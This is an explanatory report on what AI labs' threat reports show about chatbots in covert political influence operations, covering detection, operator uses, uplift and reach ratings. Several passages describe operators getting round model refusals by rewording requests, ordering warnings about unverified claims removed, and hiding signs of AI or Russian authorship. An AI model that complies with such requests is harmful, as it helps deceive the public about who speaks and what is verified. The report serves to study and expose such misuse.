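# What AI labs' threat reports show about chatbots in covert political influence operations

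## How AI labs find and report covert influence operations

A covert influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments forged documents and planted newspaper stories for this purpose long before the internet, and social media later let a small staff pose as thousands of ordinary citizens. Operators, the people who run these campaigns, now also use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to write, translate and plan. The companies that make the chatbots can see some of this use, and since 2024 they have published threat reports describing the misuse they found and the accounts they banned. Much of what outsiders know about AI in covert influence comes from these reports, and so depends on how the companies find cases and which ones they choose to publish.

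### What counts as covert influence

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". The wording has barely changed since the company's first report on the subject, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024).

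Anthropic's definition is a little wider than OpenAI's. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers efforts to manipulate public discourse with the intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence what people believe or do, "typically while concealing the activity's origin, sponsorship, or coordination". The word "typically" leaves room for cases where the publisher is known. Anthropic includes people who used Claude to write copy for RT and Sputnik, both openly Russian state outlets. The deception there lay in passing a claim through a chain of outlets until it looked independently confirmed. Counts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases may therefore not be quite comparable.

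Open propaganda has a visible sender, so audiences can discount what a state broadcaster says under its own name. Ordinary campaigning is also open. A party's leaflet may be one-sided, aimed at a narrow group or written by a chatbot, but voters know whose leaflet it is. The party's campaigning becomes covert when it invents citizens to speak for it. Anthropic describes a pro-government operator in Kenya who was preparing fake grassroots posts ahead of the 2027 general election. People who pass on a false rumour because they believe it differ from covert operators because they don't intend to deceive. An operation that uses accurate material is still covert if it misleads readers about who is supplying it.

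### The reports since 2024

The first of these reports, in February 2024, covered state-affiliated hackers who had tried out AI models. OpenAI and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, each published findings, Microsoft's in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024). OpenAI's first report on influence operations, published on 30 May 2024, covered five operations it had disrupted in three months. That October, OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) counted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that the company had disrupted since January, including hacking operations.

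OpenAI published further collections in February, June and October 2025 and in February 2026, then switched to shorter reports on one or two operations each. In June 2026 it described two clusters of accounts, likely from China, that had tried to manipulate the American debate over AI and technology policy. Its August report covered a Russian campaign built around a supposed think tank. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, covered a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that used fake journalists.

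Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025. The March report described one influence-as-a-service network, in which a private firm sold covert influence to clients. The September 2026 report described nine influence cases. Those responsible included governments, state media, commercial firms, domestic political operators and an opposition movement in exile.

The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center tracks state-run campaigns whatever tools they use, so AI is only one part of its work. Microsoft's *Russian US election interference targets support for Ukraine after slow start*, published before the 2024 US election, reported that the center was tracking at least 70 Russian actors and judged that fears of deepfake videos manipulating voters had "not yet been borne out". The center had earlier caught Chinese operators using AI-made images to mimic American voters, as Microsoft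 announced on its policy blog. Google also runs a threat tracker. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, noted before the 2024 election that Google had issued warnings similar to Microsoft's about China's growing use of AI-generated content.

AI labs decide for themselves when to publish threat reports and in what form. Brandt, who used to direct the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that labs should make these reports routine, as social media companies did over the past decade. Brandt wants a steady public record that researchers, journalists and other companies can act on.

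### What a lab sees and what a platform sees

Operators most often turn to a chatbot after they have set up email and social media accounts but before they have anything finished to post, according to OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024). A lab therefore sees prompts, drafts and sometimes whole plans. It also sees what language a user writes in, when they are active and whether they connect through a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from. A social media platform sees the posts, how far they spread, the accounts that publish them and those accounts' followers, usually after the material is already circulating.

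The drafts can reveal things that readers of the posts would not learn. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to update their bosses, which exposed campaigns that nobody had publicly attributed to Russia. One of their fronts was a research center that hired people in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees apparently did not know whom they were working for.

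A lab can also connect pieces of work that look unrelated from outside. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes an actor who wrote short English comments attacking Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident, for accounts that posed as Indians and Americans. The comments alone would have pointed to Spamouflage, a Chinese network that researchers had known about for years. But the same actor also produced long anti-American articles in Spanish, which news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador then published. OpenAI could see that the comments and articles came from the same source, which X could not tell from the comments alone, nor a newspaper reader in Lima from an article.

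Covert operators are hard to find among ordinary users because a request to translate a political comment may come from a student, a marketer or a propagandist. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of prompts that could be innocent or abusive. Patterns across many sessions help, as do automated tools. OpenAI wrote in October 2024 that its tools had cut some steps of analysis from days to minutes, though human judgement still mattered throughout. Anthropic found one commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters through its internal detection systems. Other cases begin with information from outside the company. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped off Anthropic about an operation in the Central African Republic.

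Once content leaves a lab's chatbot, the lab loses sight of it. Anthropic says its view of an operation ends once the operation is live. OpenAI acknowledged in May 2024 that it does not always know how people distribute what its models write. Its investigators can search for the text online, but they may find nothing. In February 2025 they reported comments about Chinese dissidents and American politics, some written in the voice of an English speaker called "Thompson", but they could not find them on any site.

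Companies can see more of an operation by sharing what they find. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed websites it attributed to an Iranian operation, Storm-2035. OpenAI used that lead to find the operators' ChatGPT accounts, and discovered that they were also writing for X and Instagram. OpenAI shared its findings, and Meta, which owns Instagram, confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to an Iranian campaign from 2021 that had targeted people in Scotland. Nobody had publicly connected the two operations before. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) now has a section on AI-enabled influence operations.

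Labs need outside partners for this kind of exchange. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the State Department have each cut the offices that traded information about foreign campaigns with private companies. The labs can still see what operators draft with their chatbots, but fewer people can tell them where the operators posted it.

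### The International Burke Institute

In August 2026 OpenAI published an investigation that began with a batch of AI-generated social media posts and led to a think tank. The investigators found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote prompts in Russian, asked for comments mostly in English, and told the model to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, and the users used VPNs to access them. The company judged that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia.

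The comments appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Many promoted articles on the website of the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel and a "sovereignty index" that made Russia look good. Some came from accounts with the institute's name and logo. Others came from accounts that were probably fake, which posed as everyday users but posted little besides Burke articles. One user in the cluster also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of the channels. A channel that posed as an American outlet used garbled English, promising readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

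OpenAI's models had not written the articles on the website, so the investigators had to work from the published text, as any outsider would. One article on German politics mentioned "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call an alliance of Social Democrats, liberals and Greens the *Ampelkoalition*, or traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours. *Svetofor* means traffic light in Russian and some other Slavic languages. An English or German writer was unlikely to use the word, so OpenAI concluded that someone had probably written the article in a Slavic language and machine-translated it.

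The investigators also checked 36 articles, dated from September 2025 to May 2026, that the site linked to its experts. They found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One, on migration governance, came from the Migration Policy Institute and had three authors, including Kate Hooper. The Burke site credited it to Kate Howell, a food scientist in Australia, and used Howell's photograph. OpenAI did not explain how it chose the 36 articles, so the proportion may not hold for the whole site.

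Outsiders could check some of OpenAI's account without access to ChatGPT's logs. For *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reached Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor whom the site listed as an expert. Aaronson denied any association with it. The list also included scholars who had died before the institute existed. Brandt found at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, Brandt's own employer, on the list, and none had heard of the institute. Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing what OpenAI shared. It also reported that the operators had tried to plant fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites, which OpenAI's account did not mention.

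The institute disputes all this. In a statement that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, it argued that third parties' use of its name or publications is no evidence of cooperation. That is fair as a general point, because anyone can promote a website, but it is hard to reconcile with one of OpenAI's findings. The users in Russia had also generated replies to real Substack writers, and the institute's own account posted those replies.

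OpenAI did not establish who was behind the institute. A handful of real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences and in article submissions, but the company said it could not determine how they, the institute and the users in Russia were connected. It also did not name an agency or firm as the sponsor. In its attribution, the judgement of who is behind an operation, OpenAI identified only a country, which does not show that the Russian state ordered the campaign.

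### What the published cases leave out

OpenAI had never before disrupted a Russian operation that "went to such elaborate lengths", which helps explain why it gave the Burke Institute a separate report. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI called the case studies in its October 2024 report a sample.

Labs choose striking cases to publish, which makes the published operations look more inventive than most. But labs can only publish what they catch, and clumsy operators are easier to catch. Some of those in the May 2024 report had pasted the model's refusal messages onto their own websites and social media accounts. It is hard to say which effect is larger. A rise in cases over time may also only mean that labs have more investigators. OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that it had "greatly expanded" its capacity to find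 abuse.

A bigger gap is that each lab can see only how its own models are used. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that operators increasingly seemed to use several models at once. One Russian group, the subject of OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), made videos with other companies' tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan an operation against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead anyway. They also suggested that it was part of a large programme that ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own machines. Without those reports, OpenAI would have known only about the refused request.

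The public record on GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, comes from leaked internal documents. Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained them, and the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released nearly 400 pages that September. Defense One (2025) reported that a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010. The Vanderbilt researchers said the documents indicate that GoLaxy has worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies, though nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control.

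Benson and Goldstein (2026) explain in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that GoLaxy collects social media data, builds profiles of the users it wants to reach, and engages them through AI personas that adapt to each target. According to Axios, the firm had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 American political figures and thought leaders. As described, this is targeted political persuasion, meaning the use of messages written to move a particular person or group. It is unclear whether it worked, and Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues (2025) discuss in *The GoLaxy Revelations* how hard it is to measure the effect of such a system. GoLaxy has denied the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents, which were not yet public when it reported on them.

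Axios names one of the models involved, the open reasoning model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Anyone can download that model and run it on their own computers, where no lab, including DeepSeek, would see the prompts. DeepSeek released it in January 2025, after the campaigns for which GoLaxy is best known, which concerned Hong Kong's 2020 national security law and Taiwan's January 2024 election. If GoLaxy used AI personas in those campaigns, it must have run them on a different model.

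## What the operators used the models for

Covert operators mostly use chatbots as other office workers do, for drafts, translations, background research and help with code. In the first cases OpenAI published, operators mainly used the models to write text for people to post. Since then, some operators have also used models to write their manuals, run their publishing software and decide what their fake accounts should do next.

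### Writing and translating

All five operations in OpenAI's May 2024 report used its models to write text for publication. A Russian operation that OpenAI nicknamed Bad Grammar worked mainly on Telegram, targeting people in Ukraine, Moldova, the Baltic states and the United States with short political comments in Russian and English. Doppelganger, another Russian operation, used the models to generate comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish for X and the humour site 9GAG, edit and translate articles for its own websites, and turn news stories into Facebook posts.

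Spamouflage, the Chinese network, produced posts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean for X, Medium and Blogspot. An Iranian operation called the International Union of Virtual Media wrote and translated long articles, headlines and tags for its website. STOIC, a commercial company in Israel whose activity OpenAI called Zero Zeno, published articles and comments on Instagram, Facebook, X and its own websites.

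OpenAI judged that its models let these operators produce more text, with fewer language errors, than they could have alone. Clumsy language gives foreign operators away, as it did on the supposedly American Telegram channel in the Burke Institute case. None of the five operations relied on AI alone. They also posted texts written by people and memes copied from the internet.

In a later case, the users appeared to supply text to other accounts as well as to their own network. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts linked to Rybar ("fisherman"), a network of Russian origin with a large following on Telegram. The users mostly wrote their prompts in Russian and asked for text in Russian, English and Spanish. Rybar published some of it under its own name. One user also generated batches of English comments, which then appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared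 connection to Rybar. On one occasion three Telegram channels each posted a comment from the same batch with a link to the same article, which accused Germany of building an influence network in Moldova. To anyone who followed all three channels, the posts would have looked like separate recommendations.

OpenAI could not establish how the comments got from the ChatGPT user to those accounts. Some of the accounts also posted material that OpenAI's models had not written. Rybar may have run the accounts itself or supplied content to accounts run by others. The same user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could offer clients, including a network of amplifiers and paid articles in French-language media. Another prompt concerned a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year,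 though OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the pitches.

### One story's route through Russian state media

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes four accounts whose users had Claude do editorial work for Russian state media. One user was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik's Moldovan branch.

This user gave Claude Romanian and Moldovan news, polling data and social media posts by the opposition, which Claude turned into articles in Russian. Anthropic found an exact match for one of these texts on a Telegram channel called Sputnik Moldova 2.0, where it had about 2,000 views. Slightly different versions of the headline appeared at RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency. Other pro-Kremlin publications then republished the RIA Novosti article, which made the story look independently confirmed. The same user helped spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia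 Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025.

The other desks worked similarly for different audiences. A contractor took material from Telegram channels and had Claude rewrite it in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik en Español. The contractor also supplied a Telegram channel that presented itself as independent. An employee of a Russian state outlet used Claude to write on-screen captions, news tickers and voiceover scripts based on material from newswires, the defence ministry and the foreign intelligence service. At least one of these pieces aired.

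The newsrooms already had editors and used Claude mostly for translation and sub-editing. However, when Claude marked claims as unverified, one user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. Anthropic could not determine how much of the outlets' total output passed through Claude.

### Faking a crowd

Operators without an audience have used chatbots to imitate one. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that some networks were generating replies to their own posts. In February 2026, it described a more elaborate example, a campaign to defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Some ChatGPT users in the network produced articles about the case in Argentinian Spanish, and others wrote comments for various accounts to post under them. One set of instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day.

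The Kenyan operator in Anthropic's report asked Claude for batches of 50 tweets and told it to make them look spontaneous. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator used the same method to promote retail brands, putting a link in every fifth post.

Other operators invented individual people. A user probably in Russia used ChatGPT to write articles about African politics, many of which appeared on African news websites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin. Godsin supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI searched the university's library and Norway's national research archive and found no trace of him. His photograph matched one on a St Petersburg law student's profile.

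In these cases a person still chose where and when to post. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial influence operation that let Claude make some of those choices. The operator ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with a persona and a political leaning. When a persona came across someone else's post, Claude decided whether the persona should like, share, comment on or ignore it, depending on what the client wanted. Claude also wrote the comments in the appropriate language, wrote prompts for image generators and assessed the resulting images.

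The clients were in several countries, all outside the United States, and had different political aims. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but could not confirm a link to any state. The personas mostly promoted moderate views and aimed for long-term contact with other users rather than viral posts. They engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. A bot can engage with a stranger just by liking a post, so this figure measures how active the bots were and is weak evidence of how many people paid attention.

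An operation linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, used Claude to impersonate a real activist. Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to copy the writing style, then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise AI was involved.

### Research, code and monitoring

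Operators used models for technical work from the start. Bad Grammar's operators used them to debug code for a Telegram bot, and Spamouflage's used OpenAI's models to research public social media activity and fix code for databases and websites. By 2026, some operators had built a model into their software.

LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to write articles for about 70 fake news websites. It instructed Claude to return each article in a fixed, machine-readable format, with exact character limits and links to other articles, so that software could publish the result directly. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The automation also helped to expose the network, because on 11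 September 2025 its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

One person in Bangladesh used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to produce false stories in favour of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. Each batch contained 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. A second script scheduled the finished videos on YouTube. The operators of a platform aimed at Malaysian voters used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build dashboards for managing their fake accounts.

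Some operators researched specific people. An operation that Anthropic tied to officials of the United Arab Emirates compiled files on members of the European Parliament and journalists. Russian operators at a radio station in the Central African Republic kept updated records on opposition politicians.

Google's reports on its chatbot, Gemini, describe less ambitious use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) covered influence operators linked to Iran, China and Russia. According to *America's Adversaries Use AI for Malign Influence, But Not to Great Effect* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, all three countries used Gemini to speed up their operations. Google still concluded that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be".

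By November 2025, operators were also asking Gemini to help build tools to automate parts of their work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported no evidence that the automation had succeeded, and Google had not found online any of the articles the operators generated. The tracker's February 2026 edition reached much the same conclusion and added that operators from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia were making political satire and propaganda, some of it for printed posters.

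In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that operators seemed to be getting better at building tools and were using more AI-narrated audio, but it still saw no "breakthrough capabilities". It also found videos from a pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, that joined genuine news footage to a false montage. The voiceover closely matched the real journalist's voice in the footage, probably because the makers had cloned it with AI.

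Anthropic's examples of working automation don't necessarily contradict Google's findings. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, some of which ran into the summer of 2026, and the operators who automated successfully may have preferred Claude. Google's findings may also be out of date. Google Threat Intelligence Group subtitled its November 2026 tracker *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, where "agentic" means that AI carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. But the series mostly covers hacking, so the subtitle alone is weak evidence about influence operations.

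### Planning and administration

Some operators also used chatbots for the planning, staffing and reporting to superiors that large influence operations need. For example, the ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement mainly wanted help editing status reports.

In mid-October 2025 the same user asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The user's outline had six parts. Operators would:

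- post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi
- send Japanese politicians complaints from email accounts that posed as foreign residents
- stir up anger about the cost of living
- accuse Takaichi of far-right leanings
- turn attention towards American tariffs
- spread cheerful comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a status report that followed the first five parts of the outline. The report included a hashtag that meant "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found small numbers of posts with that hashtag on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, dating from late October. A more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag appeared in November, alongside the same memes. OpenAI's models did not appear to have produced any of this material. None of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views.

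Other reports described a much larger effort, with 300 operators in the user's province alone and more than 100 tactics. One tactic was to spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs to suggest that the dissident Jie Lijian had died. In 2023, Voice of America had reported on such a rumour. OpenAI matched several other claims to online activity, but it could not verify the staffing figures, and an official who reports to superiors has reasons to exaggerate.

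Claude did more of the planning for three Iranian state institutions described in Anthropic's September 2026 report. The users tied their work to a state doctrine of "explanatory jihad", which treats propaganda as a religious and strategic duty. Claude helped them write doctrine manuals, campaign plans and guides on when to post, and helped build databases of people to target.

One user at the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of Iran's culture ministry, produced officially branded documents that set out a nine-part portfolio of influence projects abroad, as well as plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. A second group ran a "content factory" called Catapult from a seminary in Mashhad. Dozens of activists there repackaged the security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to those services. Anthropic connected the account of a third institution,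 the Bina Cultural Observatory, to a director-level official who generated messages in the voice of a Revolutionary Guards spokesperson.

Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, so the users connected through VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers. They then repeatedly told Claude where they worked, which helped Anthropic identify them.

Operators also used models for routine administration. The Russians in the Central African Republic had Claude draft employment contracts and criteria for scoring their staff's articles. They scored the articles themselves, then asked Claude which employees to keep. The Russian operators behind the research center in Latin America used ChatGPT to write internal reports. Claude and ChatGPT refused some requests in these and other cases. Some operators then reworded their requests, and others carried on without the model.

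| Report | Lab | Operation | Origin | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Bad Grammar | Russia | Short comments; fixing a Telegram bot |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Doppelganger | Russia | Comments in five languages; translating articles |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Spamouflage | China | Posts; social media research; code |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | International Union of Virtual Media | Iran | Long articles and translations |
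| May 2024 | OpenAI | Zero Zeno (STOIC) | Israel | Articles and comments |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Influence-as-a-service network | Not named | Running personas |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Rybar content farm | Russia | Posts and batches of comments |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | "Cyber special operations" | China | Editing status reports |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | State-media desks | Russia | Translating and editing news |
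| September 2026 | Anthropic | Three state institutions | Iran | Manuals, plans and target databases |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | LKM Company | France | Automated articles for fake news sites |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Pro-Awami League network | Bangladesh | Automated false stories |

### How much the models added

Uplift is what a model lets an operator do that they could not have done, or not as cheaply, without it. Anthropic thinks the uplift was considerable. It writes that the manuals, databases and staff scoring systems in its cases would otherwise have required "a staffed program office", and that Claude let individual state-media workers produce far more than they could have alone.

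OpenAI has put more emphasis on continuity, treating chatbots as a way to make familiar work easier. In May 2024 it observed that AI can change the tools operators use, but that the operators were still as prone to mistakes as their predecessors. In February 2026 it wrote that operators typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

The two views are compatible, because Anthropic is mostly estimating how much labour a model saves, while OpenAI is also asking what the result achieves. For example, a single prompt produced seven Rybar tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views, on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular had 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. ChatGPT had saved the operator the same small amount of writing in each case, and the difference in audience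 most likely came from the accounts.

Anthropic's estimate is also difficult to test, because nobody saw the same operations run without Claude. The Iranian institutions already had officials, and the Mashhad group had dozens of activists, so Claude may have saved them time rather than supplied staff they lacked. In Kenya, Anthropic found that the operator had chosen the political messages beforehand and used Claude mainly to produce text in volume and make it sound natural. The campaign against Takaichi apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help.

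The evidence that a model greatly increased an operation's capacity is stronger where a small team produced far more than it could plausibly have written on its own. One determined person could make up 300 false stories by hand in a few months, but the nearly 9,000 articles in about 20 languages that LKM Company produced through a single Claude account would normally take a newsroom and a team of translators.

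## How far the operations reached, and how reach is judged

A lab can count the articles an operator wrote with its chatbot, but it has to search the open internet to find out who read them. Until September 2026, labs mostly found few readers. In September and October, Anthropic and OpenAI published their first cases in which an operation had clearly spread beyond its own accounts and into the news. Both companies use the same scale to grade reach, the number of real people and outlets an operation's content got to.

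### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo proposed the scale in *The Breakout Scale*, published by Brookings in 2020. He was then director of investigations at Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, and later joined the investigations team at OpenAI.

Investigators rarely know what an operation was meant to achieve, so they struggle to tell whether it succeeded. Nimmo's solution was to measure how far the content travelled from where the operators first put it, using evidence that other researchers could check. There are six categories:

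- **Category One:** the content stays in one community on one platform.
- **Category Two:** it spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform.
- **Category Three:** it reaches several communities on several social media platforms.
- **Category Four:** mainstream media pick it up.
- **Category Five:** celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
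- **Category Six:** it triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

The categories are based on how content spreads rather than how many people see it. A post with a million views in one community is still in Category One, but a story may qualify for Category Four if a small newspaper reprints it, or for Category Five if one politician reacts to it.

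### The ratings from 2024 to 2026

None of the five operations in OpenAI's May 2024 report rated above Category Two. In October 2024 the company put Stop News, a Russian operation, in Category Three. A year later OpenAI found Stop News still active, making more short videos and promoting a brand called Newstop Africa alongside genuine news outlets, probably to borrow their credibility. The operators also made adverts for Russian businesses, including unlicensed gambling, which suggested they were a marketing company that did influence work for hire.

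The ratings were low again in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which covered two campaigns likely run from China. The Burke Institute campaign, which OpenAI exposed that August, was rated at the low end of Category Three. Anthropic rated eight of its nine cases in September, and OpenAI added two high ratings in October.

| Published | Lab | Operation | Category |
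|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | 2 at most |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Stop News (Russia) | 3 |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | "Tech and Tariffs" (China) | 1 |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | "Data Center Bandwagon" (China) | No number; no meaningful breakout found |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | International Burke Institute (Russia) | 3, low end |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Pro-government tweets in Kenya | 1 |
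| September 2026 | Anthropic | LKM Company (France) | 2 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Election platform aimed at Malaysia (Turkey) | 2 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran | 2 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Three Iranian state institutions | 3 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Pro-Awami League network (Bangladesh) | 3 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Operation against the Muslim Brotherhood (UAE) | 3 |
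| September 2026 | Anthropic | Radio station in the Central African Republic (Russia) | 4 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Russian state-media desks | Not rated |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | "Bogus Bylines" (Iran) | 4 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | "Dark Clark" (Russia) | 5 |

"Limited reach" fairly describes what OpenAI reported up to August 2026 and most of Anthropic's cases, but not the radio station, Bogus Bylines or Dark Clark. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence*, notes that OpenAI had not previously reported a campaign it considered high-impact.

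The table covers few cases, the labs chose which ones to publish, and the operations worked in different ways, so it is not good evidence of a rising trend driven by better models. According to Huo, OpenAI found that campaigns to place stories in established media reached more people than campaigns that relied on fake social media accounts.

Differences of one category also deserve little weight. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi network in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Nimmo's definition of that category requires several communities as well as several platforms, and Anthropic found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond those channels. It put LKM Company in Category Two on similar evidence.

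The scale fits the Russian state-media desks poorly because it is meant for operations that start small and have to break out, whereas RT and Sputnik already have audiences. Anthropic did not rate the desks, even though it concluded that state outlets, including radio and television, gave the operations in its report their widest genuine reach.

### Why volume is a poor guide to reach

Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps operators produce and translate more content but does not solve their main problem, which is distribution. Two of Anthropic's cases illustrate this.

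LKM Company published nearly 9,000 articles on its fake news sites and wrote them to rank well in search engines. It gave each site a matching X account and had more than 250 other fake accounts, many with AI-generated profile photos, comment on the articles. Fake personas also followed the sites' X accounts, and in the first few weeks the vast majority of these personas had ties to the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic found little engagement from real people.

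Anthropic said it disrupted the network before it could build a real audience, so the Category Two rating may partly reflect how early LKM was caught. Search rankings take time to build, and the same sites might have done better after another year.

In the Central African Republic, a single Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare material for the FM station Radio Lengo Songo. The operator supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points and told Claude to remove stylistic habits that might show the text was AI-written. The station broadcast the content daily, Telegram channels amplified it, and local news outlets carried it. The operation also got material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists in exchange for airtime. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four.

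The station supplied most of this reach. According to All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner Group created and funded it in 2017, years before Claude existed. Claude made the station cheaper to run and its scripts easier to produce, but the operator would have had a transmitter and local listeners anyway. Anthropic did not say how many people listened, so the rating shows only that the content had a way to reach the public.

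View counts can be as misleading as article counts. The platform aimed at Malaysian voters had about a thousand fake accounts and a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. The platform's dashboard showed millions of views and likes for a senior official, but Anthropic could not verify these figures, and the platform's sellers had a reason to show clients large numbers.

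### Dark Clark

The only Category Five operation in either lab's reports is the Russian campaign in Latin America that OpenAI named Dark Clark. Its main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, but it also interfered in domestic politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

The rating came from a hoax in Peru. The operators posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews, and Russian propaganda has long used him to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. The operators told their superiors that some schools had complied and sent back photographs. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event took place.

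A Polish outlet then ran a story about the event, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting that people who professed support for Bandera be barred from entering the country. Huo explains that OpenAI considered the operation the widest-reaching it had found because a politician had reacted publicly. One could argue for Category Six, since schools held events because of the hoax and Nimmo's definition includes "concrete action". The argument for Category Five is that no government changed a policy.

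Other hoaxes drew responses in the countries they targeted. In March 2026 the fact-checkers at Lupa Media examined a TikTok video which falsely claimed that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. The operators also circulated fake audio of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, they released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company seemed to say that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off La Paz's water. The Bolivian government issued a denial, evidently because officials thought the rumour had spread far enough to need an answer, but we can't tell from the denial how many people believed it.

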